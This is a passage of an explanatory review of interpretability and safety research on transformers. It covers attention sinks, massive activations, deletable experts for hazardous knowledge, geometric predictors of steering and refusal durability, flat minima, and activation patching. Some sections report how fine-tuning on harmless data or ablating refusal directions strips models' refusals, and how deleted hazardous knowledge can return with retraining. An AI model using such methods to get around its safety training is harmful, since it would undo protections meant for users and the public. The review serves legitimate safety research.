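| A squashing function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 512 small attention heads instead of 32 large ones | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |

A head computes its attention weights from lists of numbers called queries and keys. The second, third and fourth designs mostly removed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, but the sinks remained. Using many small heads mostly removed the sinks but raised perplexity somewhat. Gates computed from the model's current activations, which reflect the text so far, also nearly eliminated sinks, with little effect on perplexity. Gates that depended only on the token's identity or position did not eliminate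 them, which fits the idea that sinks let a head do nothing when it has nothing to add.

Removing massive activations from a trained model tests whether that model depends on them, while training a model without them tests whether they are needed at all. LLaMA2-7B breaks when those four activations are removed because its weights developed alongside them, but a model that never had them can learn to work without them.

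Models do seem to recreate massive activations if the design allows it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they appear only because the residual stream is used for too many things, by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers. It reports that the models recreated them inside the new channel, and that pressure to keep the channel sparse made them stronger. This suggests that massive activations do something useful, which is compatible with the results on normalization if other designs can do the same thing in another way.

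Sinks also form differently in different models. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured how much attention later tokens gave to the first position in GPT-2. Replacing the signal that marks a token as first with the signal for the second position reduced this attention to 3% of its usual level. Erasing the first token's content left it at 99.7%, and setting the query bias, a constant that GPT-2 adds when it computes attention, to zero reduced it to 45%. Yet each part that Ran-Milo and colleagues identified, including the query bias, is absent from many other models that still have sinks.

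*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that holding down three massive activations in Llama-3-8B removed the sink. This shows that massive activations cause the sink in this model, but the retrained models with strong sinks and few massive activations show that they need not cause it in others.

The benefit of removing sinks is harder to establish. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model scored over 10 points higher on a test with texts longer than it had seen in training. But the gate also changed how each head computes its output, which improved the model in other ways. To show that removing the sinks caused the higher score on long texts, they would need to test a model with both the gate and sinks, or one with neither.

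### The same names in image models

Diffusion transformers, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, also have tokens that attract a lot of attention. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) found the most-attended token for each attention head at each step in Stable Diffusion 3 and blocked attention to it. For 553 prompts, they compared the resulting image with one made from the same random seed without blocking.

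The images matched their prompts about as well as before, with a score change of −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). But the images themselves changed a lot. In a test that blocked the same token for all heads in a layer, the visual difference was more than six times as large as when a random token was blocked (0.347 against 0.053). Blocking 10 or 50 tokens also lowered a score that predicts which images people prefer, and lowered it more than blocking random tokens did, while the images still matched their prompts about as well.

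So these sinks affect what the image looks like, but the model doesn't need them to follow the prompt, at least as measured by automatic scores. Wu and Summa didn't ask people to judge the images, and they note that these scores could miss small errors, such as a wrong arrangement of objects. The sinks may also have little in common with those in language models. They were almost never at the first position, and over 99.9% of them were tokens from the prompt rather than parts of the image.

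Massive activations also differ in diffusion transformers, where they occur at every position in the image. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that disrupting them ruined fine detail but hardly affected what the image showed. The altered images scored higher than the originals in only 2.8% of comparisons on one quality measure and 7.8% on another. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports the same loss of detail and adds a control, in which disrupting other activations made almost no difference.

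*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) seems to disagree, since its experiments used massive activations to transfer content from one prompt's image to another's. Both findings could be true if a model carries content both in these activations and elsewhere. Disrupting the activations would then leave the content in place, but copying them into another image would still transfer it.

Even within one model, structures that look the same can do different jobs. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that analyze images rather than generate them. At some sinks, the attended token contributed almost nothing, so the head was effectively switched off. At others, the attended token sent the same substantial update to many tokens. Setting the attended token's contribution to zero changed little at the first kind of sink and a lot at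 the second.

When Fesser and colleagues trained a model with gates, the sinks that switch a head off disappeared, but the number of sinks that broadcast an update rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding a separate route for shared information reduced the number of broadcasting sinks to 0.53. With that route but no gates, broadcasting sinks were rarest (0.04 per image), but image recognition accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, so the number of sinks is a poor measure of how good a model is.

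### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Instead of looking for a structure behind a behavior, developers can build one. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to collect a model's hazardous knowledge in a few experts that a developer can delete before releasing the model. They did this as follows:

1. They added eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer. These were copies of the existing experts that the model used more for hazardous texts than for ordinary ones.
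2. They trained the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts learned to send hazardous tokens to the new ones.
3. They deleted the new experts and used an existing unlearning method to clean up hazardous knowledge in the rest of the model.

Multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%, tested hazardous knowledge. On the biology questions, the original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2%. After the cleanup, the model scored 80.8% with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them. These two versions are otherwise identical, so the experts account for the whole difference. The general knowledge score fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

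The effect also depends on which experts are deleted. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts before any cleanup lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

Deleting the new experts sometimes weakens other abilities too. For cybersecurity in Gemma 4, it lowered both the hazardous score and the school mathematics score by 9.5 points.

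Deleting experts also produces only part of the effect. The table shows Qwen3.5's biology scores before and after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before further training | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | not reported |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts deleted and cleanup, then trained without the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
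| Experts deleted and cleanup, then trained with the experts put back and deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Before further training, the cleanup alone lowered the score more than deleting the experts alone, but the experts mattered more afterwards. With cleanup alone, almost all of the lost knowledge came back, even though the training data left out the life sciences. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back for the training, the experts seem to have absorbed much of the knowledge that would otherwise have returned, and deleting the experts afterwards removed that knowledge again.

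Only the developer can do this, because people who download the public model don't get the deleted experts. If they train the model further, the closest comparison is the fourth row of the table, where the score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. That is still well below the original, but Jin and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions, and someone who wanted the hazardous knowledge back could train on hazardous texts instead.

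## Claims that internal geometry shows a model is safe or steerable

Researchers also study how a model's activations or weights are arranged, which they call its geometry. They summarize the geometry in a single number, such as the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and check whether it correlates with a behavioral trait across many models or datasets. If it does, developers might be able to use the number to predict which models will respond to steering, or which will keep refusing harmful requests after further training.

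### Measures of geometry

Separation is the distance between two groups of activations compared with the spread inside each group. Along a single direction, a common version is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / typical spread within a group

If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread and their means are three standard deviations apart (d = 3), a cutoff halfway between the means sorts about 93% of cases correctly.

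The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, does something similar with all directions at once. If μ is the difference between the two group averages,

SNR = (length of μ)² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

Stability measures whether the geometry stays the same when you compute it from only part of the data. For example, you can split the numbers in each activation into two random halves and use each half to calculate the distance between every pair of sentences. Stability is then the correlation between the two sets of distances.

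Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a score for how badly the model does on its training data, until the loss reaches a minimum. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot.

### Predicting whether steering will work

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared SNR with steerability in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Each question had one answer that showed the trait being tested and one that didn't. They calculated μ and the SNR from half of each dataset, then added multiples of μ to the model's activations on the other half. They measured steerability by how quickly the model's preference for the trait answer grew as the multiple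 increased.

The correlation between signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and steerability across all models, datasets and layers was 0.76. Removing average differences between datasets reduced it to 0.74, as did removing average differences between layers. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was lower (0.56) after controlling for datasets. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of data points, because neighboring layers of one model tend to have similar activations.

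Part of the correlation between SNR and steerability may be automatic. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't set their steering vectors to a standard length, so a longer μ pushes the model harder at the same multiple. The length of μ also determines the numerator of the SNR. On the personality datasets, squared length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. But in the two Llama models its correlation was only −0.03 and 0.12, while SNR still had correlations of 0.70 and 0.65, so length can't fully explain SNR's correlation with steerability. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would show how much length matters.

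Steering is an intervention, so these experiments show that adding μ changes the answers. But nobody changed the separation in a language model to see whether steering then worked better. Bhattarai and Alhanai varied it only in artificial activations, which they built from a known direction plus many distracting ones. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched the true direction in that data. This suggests one reason why SNR predicts steerability, but the experiment did not test steering in a model. They describe their analyses as "correlative, not causal".

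In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) tested whether stability predicts steering success, using models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers and don't write text. For 69 of these models and a set of artificial sentences with positive or negative sentiment, stability had a rank correlation of 0.77 with steering success. The correlation fell to 0.05 after Raju controlled for how well the models separated the two sentiments. For 35 models and real film reviews, it was only 0.10 without the control. Sentiment was one of the main things that varied in the artificial sentences, so a stable geometry was also one organized by sentiment, whereas real reviews differ in many other ways.

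Raju also tested a version that uses the sentiment labels, and its scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with steering success across three tasks. Raju calls this version supervised stability, but it is closer to a measure of separation, because it checks whether sentences with the same label lie closer together than sentences with different labels and involves no resampling. An ordinary separation measure did nearly as well (0.89 to 0.95), though supervised stability still had correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 after Raju controlled for two such measures.

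Raju also measured "steering success" in an unusual way, by training a probe to classify the sentences, pushing their representations along the probe's direction, and recording the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. If a strong push moves every sentence to one side of the probe's boundary, accuracy on two equally common classes drops to 50%. The drop is then the starting accuracy minus 50 points, so it is larger for models that separate the classes well. On the hardest task, pushing along the probe's direction lowered accuracy only 1.3 times as much as pushing along random directions.

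Raju never changed a model's stability and then steered it. The training method could also have affected both stability and steerability, like the model family in the earlier two-family example. Models trained on labeled pairs of sentences tended to be the most steerable, and those trained without labels the least. In another experiment, Raju disturbed the geometry of 26 models by adding noise. The more the distances between sentences changed, the more accuracy the models tended to lose (a correlation of 0.93). But noise disturbs everything in a representation at once, so this doesn't show that the changed distances caused the errors.

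### Predicting whether refusals will last

Training a model on harmless examples can make it stop refusing harmful requests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, tried to predict this from the model's activations before that training. At each layer, they looked for a direction along which activations vary much more in the safety-trained model than in its base model. Their fragility score is higher when harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart along these directions, especially in later layers, and when the directions differ from the known refusal direction.

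They then trained seven models on up to 200 harmless examples. Five of the models had been safe before this training, complying with at most 10% of harmful requests. After 200 examples, four of those five complied with every harmful request in the test. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 68% on average over three runs and had the lowest fragility score of the five.

This is weak evidence for the score. Even if the score had nothing to do with fragility, the one exception would have a one-in-five chance of having the lowest score. Gemma also complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples, so the difference appears only at the largest size. The score also fits the results after five examples, when the model with the highest score complied with 80% of requests and the others with at most 4%, but with seven training sizes to check, there was a good chance that at least one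 would fit by coincidence.

Lee and colleagues found that removing at least one of the directions they tested clearly reduced refusals in four of six models. In Mistral-7B-v0.2, for example, refusals fell from 31% to 8%, while removing a random direction left them at 28%. So some of these directions help produce refusals. But removing the kind of direction that the fragility score uses had a clear effect in only one of the six models. They also did not test whether raising or lowering the score itself made refusals more or less durable.

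### When chat formatting looks like safety training

Researchers often subtract a base model's activations from those of its safety-trained version to see what safety training changes. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking, while base models usually receive plain text. The difference in activations therefore includes the effect of the markers as well as the effect of training.

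Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, tested how much the choice of template affects the measured differences between models in three pairs. The study measured effective rank, defined here as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in those differences. Giving both models the same template reduced it from about 46 directions to 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 34 to 17 in Gemma-2-9B and from 34 to 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The usual method, which does not match the templates, would therefore have shown safety training changing the activations in two to four times as many directions as it did.

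Even with matched templates, the main direction of change still had little in common with the refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.18 to 0.39, where 1 means the same direction). Nakamura then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts, which removes whatever training does to all prompts alike. The similarity rose to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. Some of this similarity comes from how the two directions are calculated, because both include the safety-trained model's activations on harmful prompts minus those on harmless ones.

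Distinctions unrelated to safety also have a low effective rank. Those between English and French, and between questions and statements, took up only about two to three times as many directions as safety did. The evidence linking the safety directions to refusal comes from removing them. Removing the top three reduced refusals from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more.

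A ranking of models by their geometry can also depend on how the researcher formats the prompts. In the fragility study, Lee and colleagues ranked models using plain text, and harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral than in Mistral-7B-v0.3 (a peak d of 3.65 against 2.72). With chat templates, the order reversed (2.52 against 6.16).

### Flat minima

An older debate about geometry and behavior concerns flat minima. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they do better on data they haven't seen. Weights at a flat minimum don't need to be precise, which suggests that the network has found a simple pattern rather than memorized its training data.

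*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness can't explain generalization by themselves. Many networks use a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If you multiply the weights before a rectifier by 10 and divide the weights after it by 10, the network's output for every input stays the same, but its sharpness can change enormously.

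Suppose a tiny network has one weight a before the rectifier and one weight b after it, and should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. For positive a, its squared error is (ab − 1)². The weights a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give zero error and compute the same function. But the sharpness of the minimum, measured as the largest curvature of the loss there, is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling weights in this way can make the minima of larger rectifier networks as sharp as you like.

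The same problem affects measures based on activations. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) points out that you can apply any reversible linear change to a layer's activations and undo it in a later step without changing the model's behavior. If you stretch the activations tenfold along a steering vector, the vector becomes ten times as long, but adding it has the same effect on the output. Yet if 1% of the variance originally lay along that direction, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) becomes about 50 times as high. So SNR alone can't show how steerable a model is.

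These changes are artificial, and ordinary training might rarely produce anything like them, so a measure that someone can manipulate may still predict well among the models people actually train. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for generalization in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings, including network depth and batch size (the number of examples used for each update), and compared more than 40 measures.

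*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* addresses the risk that a setting might affect both a measure and generalization. A measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a rank correlation of 0.362 with generalization across all the paper's networks. The correlation would fall to 0.11 if one compared only networks that differed in a single setting and averaged over the seven settings. Measures based on sharpness did best overall, while several based on the size of the weights correlated with generalization in the opposite direction from the one expected. Even the stricter comparison can't fully separate cause from correlation. If a larger batch makes a network both sharper and worse on new data, sharpness will predict the worse performance whether or not it causes it.

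Researchers later designed training methods to find flat minima. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), these methods improved generalization on a range of tasks. But *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes good minima that such methods would probably miss. Networks trained on more data reached minima that looked sharp when measured on a smaller dataset. These minima generalized better than any of the flat minima in the study, although other sharp minima generalized worse than all the flat ones. Flatness may therefore be a useful guide for choosing between training methods on the same data, but it isn't necessary for good generalization.

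### Neurons that respond to one class

In image classifiers, some neurons respond much more strongly to one class, such as dogs, than to others. Researchers often studied these selective neurons to understand how a network works. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks need them by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity.

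Making neurons more selective lowered accuracy in every network tested. Making them less selective raised accuracy by over two percentage points in one network. In another, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by only about two points. So a trained classifier can do well with very little selectivity, even though ordinary training produces it.

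However, Ranadive, Leavitt, Morcos and colleagues found in 2023 that the effect of suppressing selectivity depends on when it is done. Selective neurons appear in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then become less common. Suppressing selectivity early on harmed the finished network, while suppressing it later had little effect. Selective neurons therefore seem to help a network learn, though most of those that remain at the end may no longer be needed, a pattern that correlations in finished networks couldn't have revealed.

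### Training the geometry up or down

The most direct way to test a claim about geometry is to train otherwise identical models, as Leavitt and Morcos did, raising the measure in some, lowering it in others and leaving it alone in the rest. Researchers would check that the measure changed, then see whether the trait changed with it. Ideally they would change the measure in more than one way, since any single method could affect the trait through something other than the measure.

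Jiang and colleagues explain why the results can be hard to interpret. An extra term in the loss can make training harder, so the model gets worse for reasons unrelated to the measure. Ordinary training may also push the measure in the desired direction already, in which case the extra term adds little even if the measure matters.

Nakamura's experiment with a small network shows another difficulty. Nakamura trained the network to follow a safety rule on certain inputs, using an extra training term to spread the effect of safety training over more directions. Nakamura then removed the 40 most important of the network's 128 directions.

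| Strength of the extra term | Effective rank, as a share of all directions | Followed the rule before removal | Followed the rule after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.18 | 96% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 94% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 86% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.41 | 71% | 10% |

When Nakamura raised the strength from 5 to 50, the effective rank stayed nearly the same, but the safety training was no longer robust. The results up to 5 alone would have suggested that a higher effective rank makes safety training robust. At 50, effective rank no longer reflected whatever had made the network robust, which is a risk whenever people train a model to score well on a diagnostic.

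In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models' safety training flatter by favoring weights where small changes do less harm. They started with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the safer one. Before an update, their method finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss sharply, then calculates the update from the loss at the changed weights. They applied these changes only to the 1% of neurons that best matched a probe for safe answers.

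The fairest comparison uses LLaMA-3-8B and the same preference loss throughout. An automatic judge counted unsafe answers to prompts like those in training and to prompts from four other safety benchmarks.

| Neurons given the flatness training | Unsafe answers, familiar prompts | Unsafe answers, other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
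| Selected for safety | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Flatness training on the selected neurons reduced unsafe answers on other benchmarks by 2.5 percentage points according to the first judge and 2.8 according to the second. Training random neurons instead made almost no difference, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. On familiar prompts, the first judge found slightly more unsafe answers and the second slightly fewer.

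The paper's main results look much stronger, but flatness can account for only a small part of the improvement. Averaged over both judges, the rate of unsafe answers on the other benchmarks falls from 22.9% with standard preference training to 0.7% with one version of the method. That version also uses a better preference loss and an outside model that scores answers for safety, and the better loss alone lowers the rate to 2.1%.

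Yang and colleagues also report that the sharpest curvature of the loss fell from 15.0 with standard preference training to 9.5 with the better loss and 6.2 with their method, while the models became safer. Because the loss function also changed, these results can't separate the effect of flatness from that of the loss function. They also didn't train any model to have sharper curvature. If doing so with the same loss and data made unsafe answers more common on unfamiliar prompts, the case that flatness helps would be much stronger.

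## Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching tests whether a structure inside a model matters. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another run and measures how the output changes. The test leaves the weights unchanged and takes less compute than retraining the model.

### A single swap

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", since John is the one giving the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task, called indirect object identification, to study GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. To test whether one of those heads matters, a researcher can do the following:

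1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, which is as similar as possible but has a different answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" calls for "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let the rest of the computation continue as usual.
4. Score the answers from all three runs.

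The usual score is a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Here it is Mary's logit minus John's. A difference of 0 is a tie, and at +4 "Mary" is about 55 times as likely as "John". The result of the swap is then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run scores +4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run +2. The recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so patching this head restored three-quarters of the difference, and "Mary" is again the more likely answer. Recovery is negative if the swap makes "John" even more likely. The recoveries of different heads need not add up to 1, because some heads depend on others or do the same job.

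The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the swap can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while swapping with an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language. If both prompts are questions about which country someone leads, a swap can't find a component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

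### The heads that find "Mary"

GPT-2 small is good at this task. Over 100,000 sentences, it gave the right name a higher score than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the sentences that the model gets wrong.

Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction from the steps above. They ran the model on the original sentence and inserted activations from a version with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. If the preference for "Mary" fell, the head had been contributing to it. They also limited each swap to the direct route from a head to a chosen target, so that it didn't change other heads along the way. This variant, called path patching, distinguishes a head that affects the output directly from one that works through a later head.

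Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, had the strongest direct effect in favor of "Mary". On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name, and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Next, the researchers looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. Inserting corrupted activations there made the name movers attend more to "John". Tracing back from those four, the researchers found heads that detect the repeated name.

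The result was a circuit, a set of components proposed to carry out one task together. It has 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | Proposed role |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first one and signals the repetition |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to signal the repetition in a second way |
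| S-inhibition | Passes the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are removed |

The signal about the repetition could contain the name itself or the position where it first appeared. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from other sentences. When the position was different, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the name was different but the position was the same, the drop was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore pass on mostly the position.

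To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model, so a good score on this test doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and compared how the two behaved. They behaved alike when the removed heads were a random set or all of one type. But when the researchers deliberately searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference. So the circuit leaves out something that the full model can use. The researchers also didn't study the MLPs closely. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm,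 but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

### Sufficient, necessary or unique

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behavior back. Inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give opposite results. Suppose a later component produces the right answer using two earlier ones, A and B:

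| How A and B combine | Restore only A | Corrupt only A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are needed | No recovery, because B is still corrupted | The behavior breaks |
| Either is enough | The behavior recovers | No effect, because B is still clean |

The name movers and their backups are closer to the second row. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

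A sufficient component may also perform only part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing.

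*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels one direction of patching "necessity" and the other "sufficiency". These labels apply only to the prompts tested and to the state of the rest of the model during the run.

Neither test shows that a component is the only one responsible for a behavior. If A passes a signal to B and B passes it to C, with no other route, then restoring any of the three brings the behavior back and corrupting any of them breaks it. All three are necessary and sufficient, so the tests can't single out one of them as the place where the behavior happens.

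### How the corruption and the score change the result

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word, instead of replacing the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and found that the methods often pick out different components.

On the indirect object task, noise seems to do more than hide which name is repeated. In clean runs, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers behaved as usual, except that the names switched roles. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the name movers gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then gave a recovery of 0.49 with noise and 1.04 with the replacement. Noise also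 made a head that normally helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters in normal use, and they recommend replacing words where possible.

The choice of score also affects which heads patching finds. After the replacement, the probability of the original right answer averaged 3%, so no swap could lower it by more than three percentage points. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to pass the threshold for an important head. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it revealed both heads.

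The choice of which word to corrupt also affects which heads are found. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers, but when they changed "Mary" and the first "John", almost every method found all three. A head that doesn't show up in one patching experiment may therefore still be important. Somewhat reassuringly, all the heads they detected by changing the second "John" belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found.

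### Patching a single direction

A head or MLP can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch single directions in its activations. They set the activations' component along that direction to its value from another run and leave the rest unchanged. They often find the direction by optimizing for one that changes the output in the desired way when patched.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

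For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the third value from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. We can instead patch the direction that points equally towards the first and second values. The runs differ by 4 in the first value and 0 in the second, but the patch splits this difference evenly between them, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, although it didn't change the third value, which normally determines the output.

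Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model choose the wrong name. One location was the MLP in layer 8, which hardly contributes to the circuit, and the other was the residual stream just after it.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
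| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the name movers don't use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model favored the wrong name on average. Patching the direction in the MLP had a sizable effect, but patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. They even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak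 evidence that the MLP has learned anything relevant.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the ineffective part can make a genuine direction fail too. In the small network, the third value carries the signal. Part of its direction has no effect, since raising the third value by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

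This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than it was. If you rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 for both this direction and the misleading one. With or without this rescaling, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, and they base their argument on GPT-2.

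For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues argue that changing 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues think a reduction of almost half is large for one component, since three like it could change the answer. Both groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost nothing in the MLP. The dispute is mainly about whether to call the MLP's hidden pathway an illusion or a discovery about the network. Either way, someone who wants to know how the model normally does the task should patch the whole component as well as the direction.

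### Where a model stores facts

The best-known attempt to locate something by patching is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They gave 1,000 prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the clean activations one place at a time. They called this method causal tracing.

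Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

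The effect is less sharply localized than it appears from these numbers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle layers was only a fifth to a half as high. The usual version of causal tracing for MLPs also restores several neighboring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five layers together had 1.75 times the combined effect of restoring each one separately, and that the peak for single layers was fairly weak.

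Meng and colleagues tested their theory by editing facts. They treated an MLP's output matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value that represents what the model knows about it. To insert a new fact, they searched for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, and changed the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

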